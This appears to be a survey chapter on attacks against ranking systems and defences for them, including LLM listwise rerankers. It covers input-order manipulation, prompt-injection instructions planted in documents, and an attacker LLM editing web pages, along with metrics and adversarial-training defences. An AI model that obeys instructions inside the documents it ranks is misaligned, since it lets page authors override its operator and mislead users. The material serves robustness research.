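A listwise language model receives the query and the documents in one prompt and writes out their identifiers, best first. As *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) explains, developers can train such a model to predict each identifier from the prompt and the identifiers it has already written. The probability of a whole order *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ for a prompt *X* is then

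$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid X, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Every prediction in this formula uses a prompt that contains the edited page, so editing one document can also swap the order of two others. The other two rankers score each document separately, so an edit changes only that page's score, and the remaining documents keep their order relative to each other.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, replace the missing score with the probability that the model names the target first. If the target's name consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, the attacker lowers

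$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(t_j \mid X, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

by adding text to the target's description. A second term rewards text that the language model finds likely, which keeps the addition readable. It counts for more at positions where the model is confident about the next word.

Like the hinge losses, this loss can fall without any change in the list. Suppose the target's name is a single token with a 1% chance of coming first, while a rival has a 60% chance. Raising the target's chance to 20% lowers the loss from 4.6 to 1.6. But if the rival is still the most likely choice and the model always writes the most likely name, the rival still comes first. The loss also doesn't directly reward ranking the target second rather than last.

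Xing and colleagues tested the attack on lists of ten products with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They shuffled the products for every run, so a target without added text should average rank 5.5. With 30 added tokens, its mean rank was between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and the kind of product. With an earlier attack, STS, the mean rank was worse than 5.5 in all twelve combinations of model and product kind. The original tests of STS had always placed the target last in the prompt, so they could not separate the effect of the added text from that of the target's position.

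When the output is ordinary prose, even the rank needs a definition. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) attacks systems that read web pages and write recommendations. If the answer lists *L* items and mentions the target only outside the list, the study ranks the target *L* + 1. Among the confirmed successes, 58 answers listed the target first, and four named it as the top recommendation without giving a list. The attacker is another language model, which edits the page, reads the new answer and tries again. In one run against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the page dropped out of the ranking when the attacker repeated a claim on many links, and came first after the attacker removed most of the copies.

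### Promotion by reordering the input

A prompt has to list the candidates in some order, even if they have no natural one, and that order can change how a language model ranks them. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three language models the same 25 films or books in 20 different orders. They read the rankings directly from the models' probabilities, which removes the randomness of generating text. Kendall's tau between two rankings averaged 0.58 to 0.70, which means that changing only the input order reversed 15% to 21% of the pairs on average. A candidate's rank before an attack is therefore meaningful only as an average over many input orders.

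Input order can affect a language model's ranking partly because most models process each document using the ones before it but not the ones after it, as *ResRank* (2026) explains. Reversing the input order lowered ResRank's average performance on a group of document search benchmarks by more than 6 points. The favoured positions vary between models. In one of the tests by Bito and colleagues, candidates near the end of the prompt reached the top five more often than those near the start.

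Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, exploit this weakness without changing any document. The attacker sends a ranking service the same 25 candidates in up to 50 random orders and keeps the order that gives the target its best rank. The budget is the number of orders tried. Zhang and colleagues count the attack as successful if the target's average rank is outside the top five but at least one order puts it in the top five. The targets were items the user had no recorded interest in.

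On film recommendations, the attack succeeded for 12.0% of targets with a fine-tuned Llama model of 3 billion parameters, and the best sequence raised the target by 3.3 places on average. A single random sequence succeeded for only 2.3%. Across eight models, the success rate was much higher for books, reaching 57%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on position when the descriptions contain little information about what the user would like. Larger models were not consistently safer, up to the 14 billion parameters tested.

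This model computes a score for each candidate, but the score depends on the candidate's position in the prompt. When a model scored each candidate separately, the attack never succeeded. Telling the listwise model to ignore the sequence didn't help, and the attack's success rate was between 12.0% and 13.0% for all five wordings of that instruction.

A tester can estimate the risk without running the attack by measuring how much a model's rankings agree across random sequences. Over 24 combinations of model and dataset, higher agreement went with a lower attack success rate (a correlation of −0.97, or −0.78 after allowing for differences between the datasets).

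The attack requires control over the sequence, which a customer of a ranking service may have but someone who can only edit a web page usually doesn't.

### Instructions inside a document

A language model used to rank documents may follow instructions in those documents as if they came from its operator. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends an earlier study of this weakness. One kind of inserted text is an instruction to choose the document that contains it, and another redefines what counts as relevant. The attacker can do this without gradients or score estimates, provided the model follows the inserted instruction.

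In the first experiments, each model received two or four documents, with the text inserted into one it had not ranked first. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the attacked document in over 99% of cases when choosing one document from two or four. When it ordered four documents, the first kind of text moved the attacked one to the top in 54.6% of cases, and the second kind did so in 99.9%.

Larger models were generally more vulnerable. In choices between two documents, for example, the attack that redefines relevance succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B in 3.3% of cases and against Qwen3-32B in 95.4%. The smallest model in the family, Qwen3-0.6B, was an exception, at 75.3%.

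A second test measured what happens to a full search. A language model re-ranked 100 documents by repeatedly choosing the best of four, and Yin and colleagues inserted the text into every document labelled irrelevant. The table gives NDCG over the first ten results, where a plain keyword search scored 0.506:

| Model | No attack | Range over four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074–0.297 |
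| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.160–0.401 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.090–0.269 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691–0.714 |

Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, was almost unaffected. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reason is its separate encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions before the model writes anything. But Flan-T5 was the only family in the study with this design, and its training also differed from the others', so the design may not explain the result. Flan-T5-XL also could not produce a valid ordered list with the study's prompts, even without an attack.

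Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rarely identify and edit every irrelevant document. The fall in NDCG shows that such an attack can ruin search results, but it doesn't show how high one seller's page would climb if it alone contained an inserted instruction, or if dozens of competitors had added the same one.

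## How is the damage to a ranking measured?

Researchers measure the effects of ranking attacks using R@1, mAP, NDCG, normalised rank, Kendall's tau and several kinds of success rate. The choice of measure can change which of two attacks appears worse, even on a very short list.

### Three attacks on one list

Suppose a search returns ten items, with the three positives in places 1, 2 and 5. The average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 = 0.867. Attack A moves the last item, a negative, to the top. Attack B sends the second and third positives to the bottom. Attack C swaps the first two positives.

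| List | Places of the positives | First result | Average precision | Dropping rate | Mean rank of positives | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 5 | right | 0.867 | – | 2.67 | 1 |
| Attack A | 2, 3, 6 | wrong | 0.556 | 35.9% | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| Attack B | 1, 9, 10 | right | 0.507 | 41.5% | 6.67 | 0.47 |
| Attack C | 1, 2, 5 | right | 0.867 | 0% | 2.67 | 0.96 |

Tau here compares each list with the clean one. Ten items make 45 pairs. In attack A, the promoted item overtakes the other nine, which reverses nine pairs, so tau is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.60. Attack B reverses twelve pairs and attack C reverses one.

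Attack A succeeds completely by R@1, while attack B has no effect. B is slightly worse than A by average precision. It is far worse by mean rank, because it pushes the positives down four places on average and A pushes them down only one.

The right measure depends on how people use the list. A robot that takes its position from the first result gets the wrong position after attack A but is unaffected by attack B. For an investigator looking for every sighting of a person, attack B is worse because it hides two of the three sightings, while attack A only makes the investigator check one irrelevant result.

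Attack C leaves average precision unchanged because that measure treats all positives alike. The swap matters only to someone who cares which positive comes first, such as two sellers of the same lamp. Tau does register it, but tau over a whole list is a poor measure of promotion. Moving the last of *n* items to the top reverses *n* − 1 pairs, which gives

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4}{n}$$

If an attack moves the last item to first place and leaves the others in order, Kendall's tau between the original and attacked rankings is 0.60 for ten items, but 0.99993 for the 60,500 images of the Stanford Online Products test set. Tau is therefore more useful when it covers only the items whose order the attacker wants to control.

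| Attacker's goal | Suitable measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong first result | R@1 | how far the true matches fell |
| True matches lost throughout the list | mAP, or its dropping rate | which items replaced them |
| No true match on the first page | success rate at *k* | whether lower-placed matches also fell |
| One item promoted or demoted | that item's rank before and after | what happened to the other items |
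| Chosen items in a chosen order | tau among those items, with their mean rank | the rest of the list |

The choice of metric can also change which published attack looks stronger. *Query Attack via Opposite-Direction Feature* (2018), another version of the study by Zheng and colleagues, reports both R@1 and mAP for its label attacks on Market-1501. With a budget of 8 levels, the attack that steps away from the predicted person left an R@1 of 28.12% and an mAP of 18.60. The attack that aims for the least likely person left an R@1 of 29.90% and an mAP of 17.93. The first attack did more damage by R@1 but less by mAP. Both gaps are small, so the two attacks are probably about equally strong at this budget.

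Publishers and search companies may also need different measures of an attack's effect. For publishers, *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (2024) reports how often the attack improves a page's rank and by how many places on average. For search companies, it reports NDCG and precision over the first ten results in two extreme cases. In the worst case only irrelevant pages contain the attack, and in the best case only relevant pages do, which could even improve the company's scores.

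*Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a measure suited to misinformation. This measure is the share of helpful documents that rank below a harmful document, averaged over all harmful documents. If the item that attack A promotes were harmful and the three positives helpful, the attack would raise it from 0% to 100%.

### Success at 1, 5 and 10

Studies of attacks on systems that match photographs with captions usually count an attack as successful if no correct result remains in first place. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* argues that this criterion is too weak, because the correct result may have dropped only to second or third place, which does the system little harm.

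Its own attack, SADCA, used the model ALBEF to compute perturbations, which were then tested on a version of CLIP. When the query was a photograph, the success rate was 81.10% for first place, 62.10% for the first five and 55.08% for the first ten. So in roughly a quarter of cases, a correct caption lost first place but remained in the top ten. When the query was a caption, the rates were 82.83%, 68.89% and 61.49%. These may fall more slowly because each caption has only one correct photograph to displace, while each photograph has several correct captions.

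The choice of *k* can also change which attack looks better. The study computed two older attacks on the model TCL and tested them on another version of CLIP, again with photographs as queries:

| Attack | Success at 1 | Success at 5 | Success at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-AET | 59.77% | 39.22% | 30.07% |
| SGA with added image transformations | 58.49% | 41.33% | 32.34% |

SA-AET more often removes the correct captions from first place, but the modified SGA more often removes them from the top ten.

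If the rates cover the same queries, they can't rise with *k*, because a result missing from the first five is also missing from first place. This makes some misprints easy to spot. One row of the study's results gives 48.47%, 99.47% and 17.89% for one model and 99.87%, 25.13% and 99.38% for the next, so the two middle figures have evidently been swapped.

Even when measured at several values of *k*, this success rate depends only on the highest-ranked positive. In the ten-item example, attack A succeeds at *k* = 1 and fails at *k* = 5. Attack B fails at every *k*, although it moves two of the three positives to the bottom.

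A promotion attack succeeds when it moves an item into the first *k* places, so the count should leave out items that were already there. *EMPRA* (2024), an attack on text rankers, counts only documents that started outside the top *k*. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, also separate the items that enter from the items that leave. They study whether text in a listing can change how an AI agent ranks seven options, and use the top two places as their main test. They compare each item's rank before and after the change, keeping its competitors and its position in the prompt the same.

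If *b* is the share of items in the top *k* before the attack, the share afterwards is

$$b\,(1 - \text{exit rate}) + (1 - b)\,(\text{entry rate})$$

With two places among seven items, *b* averages 2/7, or 29%. Suppose 40% of the items outside the top two enter the top two and half of those inside drop out. The overall share rises to 43%, which hides the harm to sellers whose products were already doing well. Davidson and colleagues found a milder case. When they added only a claim that a product did not contain a made-up ingredient, the overall share hardly changed, but items already in the top two had a slight risk of dropping out.

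### Attacked accuracy as a share of clean accuracy

Two models rarely have the same accuracy before an attack, so their scores under attack are hard to compare. Bai and colleagues therefore divide the mAP under attack by the clean mAP. This ratio is one minus the dropping rate, so it is 0.64 for attack A and 0.59 for attack B.

They introduced it to compare HACNN and Mancs. In most settings, HACNN kept the higher mAP under attack. An exception came on DukeMTMC-reID, with perturbations computed on ResNeXt-50 in a single large step:

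| Model | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACNN | 64.44 | 41.42 | 0.64 |
| Mancs | 72.89 | 42.87 | 0.59 |

Bai and colleagues conclude from the ratios that HACNN is more robust than Mancs, which is fair if robustness means losing a smaller share of accuracy. But Mancs returns better lists both with and without the attack, so an operator choosing between the two on these figures should prefer it. The ratio is most informative when reported with the two numbers used to calculate it.

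### One score for many attacks

A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and a model may resist one and fail against another. Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed an empirical robustness score, which averages the results of nine white-box attacks. Four are their own attacks, which promote or demote one candidate for one query without trying to protect the rest of the list. Three others are Tolias and colleagues' target-matching attack, embedding shift, and Wang and colleagues' mis-ranking attack.

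The remaining two are new and simple. One moves the query towards the nearest negative. The other, a simplified version of *QAIR*'s goal, is meant to push the original first result out of the top four.

Each result becomes a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. The table gives the conversions, where *z* is the measured value. It also gives the scores on Stanford Online Products of two ResNet-18 models, one with adversarial training and one without. The attack budget was 8 levels.

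| Attack | Measured value *z* | Score | Undefended | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote, candidate perturbed | normalised rank (%) | 2*z* | 0.2 | 48.2 |
| Demote, candidate perturbed | normalised rank (%) | 100 − *z* | 0.7 | 89.5 |
| Promote, query perturbed | normalised rank (%) | 2*z* | 0.4 | 45.4 |
| Demote, query perturbed | normalised rank (%) | 100 − *z* | 0.9 | 90.6 |
| Match a target image | cosine similarity | 100(1 − *z*) | 15.5 | 74.7 |
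| Embedding shift | distance moved | 100(1 − *z*/2) | 15.8 | 73.4 |
| Embedding shift | R@1 (%) | *z* | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Mis-ranking | R@1 (%) | *z* | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| Move towards nearest negative | R@1 (%) | *z* | 6.3 | 27.8 |
| Push out the first result | share of queries where it stays in the first four (%) | *z* | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| **Average** | | | **4.0** | **50.8** |

The nine attacks give ten scores because embedding shift appears twice. The final score is the plain average of all ten. The hardened model does better in every row, so the difference between 4.0 and 50.8 reflects a real improvement.

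Under the three attacks that the study scores by R@1, the hardened model puts a correct match first for only 21% to 28% of queries, so its score of 50.8 does not mean that it withstands half of the attacks. Its best scores come from demotion, where the conversion from rank to score is generous. The 89.5 in the second row means that a candidate from near the top ended up, on average, 10.5% of the way down the list. In this database, that is about 6,350th place, too far down for any shopper to see.

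The scores also have different maximums. If an attack had no effect, the demotion scores would be close to 100, but the R@1 scores could be no higher than the model's clean R@1, which is 47.5% for the hardened model. Two of the ten scores, for matching a target and for distance moved, depend on embeddings rather than on the list, and they make up about four fifths of the undefended model's overall score of 4.0.

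Zhou and colleagues did not test black-box, transferred or universal attacks because a model that resists a simple white-box attack should also resist a harder one. This is reasonable if PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation in each test. But when they tried to dictate the order of 25 candidates, PGD did not, and a search without gradients did better.

### Losses, starting ranks and list lengths

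An attack's loss can fall a long way without changing any rank, so a falling loss is not evidence of damage. A tiny change in the loss can also move an item past hundreds of candidates if they all lie at almost the same distance from the query.

The same caution applies to other scores that guide an attack. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, a language model scores the quality of each answer to help the attacker improve the next attempt. This score can rise when the answer repeats the attacker's claims without changing the order, so the study measures success by rank alone. Karmakar and colleagues report the average gain in a document's relevance score, but alongside the average number of places it rises.

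An average rank after an attack also means little without the rank before it. In the tests of Zhou and colleagues, items to promote start at about 50% on average, and items to demote start near the top. A final average of 40% therefore means that a promotion attack nearly failed or a demotion attack worked very well. Promotion can change the average by at most 50 percentage points and demotion by almost 100, so the robustness score doubles the rank for promotion.

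Starting ranks vary slightly in demotion attacks. When perturbing a candidate, Zhou and colleagues pick queries from the 1% of images nearest to that candidate. But the candidate may not be among the 1% of images nearest to the query, because the query may lie in a more crowded region. On MNIST, these candidates started at an average rank of 2.0%. An item that starts in first place can't rise, so Karmakar and colleagues leave out the top ten documents and report success separately for those starting at ranks 11 to 20, 21 to 30 and so on.

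The size of the database matters just as much. Suppose an attack moves a query's only positive from first place to behind five negatives in a database of 1,000 images. In a database of 100,000 with the same mix of images, the same attack would put it behind about 500. The normalised rank is about 0.5% in both cases, but the positive stays in the top ten only in the small database. A small database also makes promotion attacks look more successful, because an item placed at random reaches the top ten of 200 images 5% of the time, but the top ten of 5,000 only 0.2% of the time.

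Cutting off the list can even make an attack appear to improve the ranking. If the service shows only five of the ten items in the earlier example, attack B leaves one visible positive, in first place. A program that divides by the number of visible positives would report an average precision of 1, up from 0.867 before the attack. Dividing by all three positives gives 0.33.

Too few queries make small differences unreliable. Tolias and colleagues used only the first 50 queries of two photograph collections, to keep the number of attacks manageable. That was enough to check whether mAP stayed roughly the same, which was their aim. But if an attack succeeds on half of 50 queries, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the gaps between published attacks.

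### What counts as the correct list?

R@1 and mAP compare the attacked list with the true matches. The success rate in *QAIR* instead compares it with the results the system returned before the attack, assuming those were good. It therefore measures how much the attack changed the results, but not whether it made them less accurate.

That assumption often fails on the bird photographs, where the clean model put a wrong species first for 39% of queries. Removing one of these wrong results still counts towards the attack's success. The comparison can also miss harm. In the ten-item example, the original top three results are two positives and a negative. Attack A removes the negative from the top three and attack B removes a positive, but the overlap with the original top three is two items in both cases.

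Low clean accuracy causes a related problem, because it leaves little accuracy for an attack to remove. A system that returned the same list for every query would have a ratio of attacked to clean mAP of exactly 1, because no perturbation of the query could change its output.

Something close to this happened when Zhou and colleagues tested models on bird photographs. One of their hardened models found a correct first match for only 6.3% of clean queries (its R@1), yet its robustness score was 20.6. An undefended model, trained on triplets chosen in the same way, had an R@1 of 48.2% but scored only 4.3 for robustness.

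Nearly half of the hardened model's score came from how little the attack moved its embeddings. The average shift was only 0.013 on a sphere two units across, so the model scored 99.4 out of 100 on that measure. But when the attack tried to match an image to a randomly chosen one, their similarity reached 1.000. An attack that barely moves embeddings can't bring distant ones together, so the model must already have placed most images at almost the same point. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model can reduce embedding shift by shrinking the space it uses.

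Clean accuracy therefore belongs next to every robustness figure, particularly for hardened models. Kira and colleagues estimate that several earlier defences lower clean R@1 by about 15 to 26 points on photographs of birds and products.

Success rates also need a baseline measured on clean inputs. The study that introduced SADCA also asked general-purpose models whether a caption described a picture, and counted a wrong answer as a successful attack. The success rate against GPT-5 was 78.61% with perturbed inputs, but it was already 23.88% with clean ones.

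## How are models trained to resist ranking attacks?

The standard defence for classifiers is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a contest between an attacker and the network:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The network's weights θ are then updated to lower the loss on the perturbed image. With the triplet loss, this tends to produce a useless model.

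### Why strong attacks collapse the embeddings

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, define the hardness of a triplet as

$$H = d(q,p) - d(q,n)$$

For embeddings of length one, *H* lies between −2 and 2, and a positive value means that the negative ranks first. With a margin of 0.2, the triplet loss is max(0, *H* + 0.2).

Suppose a good model places the positive at a distance of 0.5 from the anchor and the negative at 1.0, so the triplet loss with a margin of 0.2 is zero. A strong attack on all three images might change these distances to 1.2 and 0.3, raising the loss to 1.1. A model that maps every image to the same point has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet, and no perturbation can raise it. This collapsed model therefore has the lower loss on attacked triplets, so training can drift towards it.

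Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020, when their training loss diverged, and identified it as collapse in 2021. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked it during training in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*. The average distance between embeddings shrank sharply. The gap between negatives and positives, divided by that average, fell well below zero and then fluctuated around zero.

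Another difficulty is that the metric learning loss for one image depends on the other images in the batch, whereas a classifier's loss depends only on the image and its label (*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, 2021).

### Limiting how far an embedding can move

In their 2020 defence, Zhou and colleagues reasoned that promotion and demotion both require moving embeddings a large distance, though in different directions. They therefore replace each image in a triplet with the perturbed version whose embedding is farthest from its clean position, rather than perturbing images to attack the triplet loss. Training on these images with the usual triplet loss converges.

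The defense worked well on handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.3, attacks demoted a candidate for one query to only 7.0% of the way down the list, compared with 93.9% on the undefended model, and R@1 fell by less than a percentage point. On Stanford Online Products, the protection was weak and R@1 fell from 63.1% to 46.4%. With a budget of about 2.5 pixel levels, attacks still promoted a random product to 7.5% of the way down the list and demoted one from near the top to 66.4%.

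In 2021, Zhou and colleagues attributed the weakness to perturbations that move samples in uncontrolled directions. A perturbed negative may land on the far side of the query's cluster, where training to push it away from the query moves it in the wrong direction. A perturbation can also make a hard triplet easy, so its loss is zero and the network learns nothing from it.

Leaving the query clean steadies the gradients. In a test of the first explanation, this change raised the empirical robustness score on Stanford Online Products from 31.7 to 47.2 and also raised clean R@1 slightly.

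### The anti-collapse triplet

Their 2021 replacement perturbs only the positive and the negative, and pulls them towards each other:

$$\min_{r_p,\,r_n}\; \lVert f(p+r_p) - f(n+r_n)\rVert$$

The network then trains on the triplet loss with the clean query and the two perturbed candidates, which forces the network to separate the candidates again. If the attack succeeds completely, the two candidates are at the same point, the hardness is zero and the loss equals the margin. Going further wouldn't improve the attack's objective, so the attack doesn't produce the extreme triplets that cause collapse. The moves also have a consistent direction, unlike those in the 2020 defence.

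On bird photographs, the anti-collapse triplet gave a clean R@1 of 27.5%, compared with 8.5% for the 2020 defence. The undefended model scored about twice as high, at 53.9%.

The method depends on an attack that brings the candidates close together, which takes many PGD steps. With two steps per training update, Zhou and Patel measured a robustness score of 5.8 on the bird dataset, only slightly above the 3.8 of an undefended model. The score rose to 33.9 with 32 steps, but each update then needed 33 passes through the network.

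### Choosing how hard the triplet becomes

Zhou and Patel return to attacking the triplet directly, but stop the attack at a chosen hardness *H*_D. With *H̃* as the hardness of the perturbed triplet, the attacker minimises

$$\bigl(\max(0,\; H_D - \tilde H)\bigr)^2$$

Until the target is reached, each PGD step is the same as a step that raises the triplet loss. A target of 2 gives full adversarial training, and a target equal to the clean hardness gives ordinary training. The table shows what happened on the bird photographs with targets in between, using eight PGD steps and a budget of 8 levels:

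| Target hardness | Clean R@1 | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 37.8% | 31.2 |
| −0.1 | 36.8% | 33.8 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 29.7 |
| rises from −0.2 towards 0 as the loss falls | 38.0% | 32.4 |

The margin for error is small. When the target was zero, so that the negative became only as close as the positive, the model collapsed. Any two images could be made to match perfectly, yet the robustness score was nearly as high as for the working models. The anti-collapse triplet has the same limit but does not collapse, perhaps because its attack is less direct and often doesn't reach that limit.

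The rising target in the last row keeps the attacks mild while the network is still learning to tell birds apart. It gave the best clean accuracy, though only slightly better than the fixed targets.

On photographs of cars, the full method had a clean R@1 of 60.2%, compared with 62.5% for the undefended model and 43.4% for the anti-collapse triplet. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of this comes from favouring hard triplets in training. The anti-collapse method gained less robustness with the same choice of triplets, so the direct attack also contributes something.

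### Perturbing the query and the candidates in turn

An attack that moves the query and both candidates can move each image less than an attack that moves only the query or only the candidates. Suppose the three images lie on a line and the attacker wants to raise the hardness by 0.4. Each image has to move by 0.1 if all three move, but by 0.2 if only the query or only the two candidates move. Tian and colleagues conclude that joint attacks expose the network to movements that are too small, so they perturb the queries in one batch and the candidates in the next.

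Larger movements bring back the danger of collapse. To see it coming, Tian and colleagues compute a version of hardness that gives more weight to the images nearest the query:

$$C = d_\omega(q,p) - d_\omega(q,n)$$

where *d*_ω is a weighted average distance. The candidate attack stops when *C* reaches zero. The attack on queries has an extra term that pushes them towards the nearer half of the negatives. When Tian and colleagues used ordinary hardness to guide training in place of *C*, the model collapsed.

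The next table compares the four defences at a budget of 8 levels. Attacked R@1 is the R@1 measured under an embedding-shift attack on the query.

| Defence | Birds, clean / attacked | Cars, clean / attacked | Products, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.9 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 | 62.9 / 0.0 |
| embedding shift (2020) | 8.5 / 1.4 | 30.7 / 2.9 | 46.0 / 9.6 |
| anti-collapse triplet (2021) | 27.5 / 11.1 | 43.4 / 16.3 | 47.5 / 21.2 |
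| chosen hardness (2022) | 34.9 / 17.9 | 60.2 / 30.3 | 46.8 / 39.1 |
| alternating attacks (2023) | 34.9 / 21.6 | 60.7 / 39.1 | 48.3 / 43.2 |

Each defence improves on the one before it under attack, and the last needs only half as many PGD steps as the others did in these tests. But even with the best defence, fewer than half of attacked queries return a correct result, and clean R@1 falls by 15 to 19 points on the bird and product datasets.

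The alternating method does worse than the anti-collapse triplet on one test, in which an attacker tries to match a bird photograph to a random other one. The attacker reached a cosine similarity of 0.97 against the alternating method and 0.47 against the anti-collapse triplet. Tian and colleagues leave this test out of their robustness score, arguing that cosine similarity doesn't suit models that use Euclidean distance. But for embeddings of length one, the two measures rank images in the same order, and a similarity of 0.97 corresponds to a distance of about 0.24. The embeddings have probably moved closer together without collapsing completely.

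### Fine-tuning a strong model with an anchor

All of these defences use a small network, ResNet-18. Kira and colleagues start from released models that already work well, SuperVLAD and BoQ, and fine-tune them to resist attacks on the query. Their method, ARAFT, lowers a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{rank}}\bigl(f_\theta(x')\bigr) + \lVert f_\theta(x') - f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

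The clean term is the models' original training loss. In the other two terms, *x′* is the query after a five-step attack that raises the raw rank score, *f*_θ is the model in training, and *f*₀ is a frozen copy of the released model.

The rank term uses a soft rank, which replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth step. Let *p* be the hardest positive, meaning the photograph of the same place that lies farthest from the query, and let *n* run over the five nearest negatives:

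$$\tilde r = 1 + \sum_{n} \sigma\!\left(\frac{d(x',p) - d(x',n)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ is 0.05. If the positive is at distance 0.60 from the query and the negatives are at 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the terms are 0.73, 0.40, 0.12, 0.02 and almost 0. The soft rank is then 2.27, while the true rank is 2. The loss is close to zero when the soft rank is below 1.5, and above that it grows roughly in proportion to the excess.

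Requiring even the farthest positive to be closer to the query than the negatives keeps nearly every query useful for training. Protecting only the closest positive would be enough for R@1, but the loss would then be almost zero whenever one positive was safe, so the network would learn nothing from most queries.

The last term, the anchor, trains the model to place the attacked query where the released model put the clean one. A rank loss alone allows any rearrangement of the embeddings that keeps positives ahead of negatives, including one that ruins what the model learned earlier. The anchor rules out most of these rearrangements, and because its targets are fixed and spread out, mapping every image to one point would produce a high loss. Kira and colleagues also stop training if the nearest neighbours of 256 validation photographs differ too much from the original ones.

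Before the experiments, the researchers decided that the defence could lower clean R@1 on a validation set by at most 5 points, and they kept the most robust version within that limit. Plain adversarial training, with a hinge loss and no anchor, produced no version within the limit. On SuperVLAD, it had lost 9.5 points after three epochs, compared with 2.2 for ARAFT.

The table gives mean R@1 over four test sets, with each method at its most robust version:

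| Model | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, as released | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD, ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| SuperVLAD, plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| BoQ, as released | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BoQ, ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |
| BoQ, plain adversarial training | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |

ARAFT matches plain adversarial training against attacks with a budget of 2 levels and keeps about ten more points of clean accuracy. It falls behind at 4 levels, and at 8 levels, twice the budget it trained on, it retains almost no accuracy under attack. Plain adversarial training is the better choice for an operator who expects strong attacks and can tolerate poor clean accuracy.

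The 5-point limit did not hold on the test sets, where SuperVLAD lost 12.3 points on average. It lost only 1.6 points on street photographs of Pittsburgh, but 17 on Nordland, a railway line filmed in different seasons, and 21 on SPED, which also has large changes in appearance. Some of this loss comes from fine-tuning itself, since a copy of SuperVLAD trained on the same data without attacks lost 6.5 points on Nordland.

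### Which parts of the defence matter

Kira and colleagues changed one component at a time on SuperVLAD. The robust score here is the mean validation R@1 under attacks of 2 and 4 levels:

| Positive protected | Rank loss | Anchor weight | Clean R@1 lost | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hardest | soft rank | 1 | 4.6 | 47.3 |
| hardest | soft rank | 2 | 3.7 | 44.3 |
| closest | soft rank | 1 | within 5 | 42.1 |
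| closest | hinge | 1 | within 5 | 42.1 |
| closest | soft rank | 0 | 11.1 | 50.8 |

Protecting the hardest positive adds 5.2 points, which exceeds the differences of at most 1.1 points between repeated runs of the same variant. The anchor serves to preserve accuracy. Removing it makes the model more robust but more than doubles the accuracy lost on clean inputs.

The soft rank and the simpler hinge tied when the closest positive was protected, and their test-set results were within 0.6 points of each other. Kira and colleagues didn't train a hinge version with the hardest positive, so there is no evidence yet that the soft rank helps. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' universal attacks, a listwise loss improved on a pairwise one by only about 2 points.

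Training also has to update the whole network. In short trial runs, models with the first four or eight encoder blocks frozen had robust scores of at most 0.15, compared with 35.4 when all layers could train.

### Checking for gradient masking

A defence can appear to work because it makes the gradients useless to the attacker, for example by flattening the loss around each image. PGD then stalls although harmful perturbations exist. This is gradient masking, and Kira and colleagues ran four checks for it on SuperVLAD:

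- An attack with 100 steps and an adaptive step size gave the same R@1 as a plain 20-step attack, to within 0.4 points.
- On one test set, using 500 steps or three restarts changed nothing.
- R@1 never rose when the budget grew.
- With a budget of about 32 levels, R@1 fell to zero.

A model with masked gradients would probably fail at least one of these. But all four rely on gradients, and Kira and colleagues didn't try gradient-free or transferred attacks. Those would be worth testing, because a gradient-free search beat PGD when Zhou and colleagues tried to dictate the order of 25 candidates.

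### Pedestrian search

Another team, Zhou and colleagues, built a defence for person re-identification around their 2025 finding, described earlier, that some robustness is in the discarded last layer. During training, their attack moves a photograph away from the same person's other photographs and towards those of the least similar person. The defence then randomly varies the size of the perturbation and gives the perturbed image a mixed label, partly the true person and partly the person it moved towards.

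One defense adds an image generator that makes extra pictures of people who have few photographs, or whose photographs come mostly from one camera. A second network learns to tell clean embeddings from attacked ones, while the encoder learns to make them hard to tell apart. Finally, each update must also improve results on a held-out part of the batch, which is meant to prepare the model for people it has never seen.

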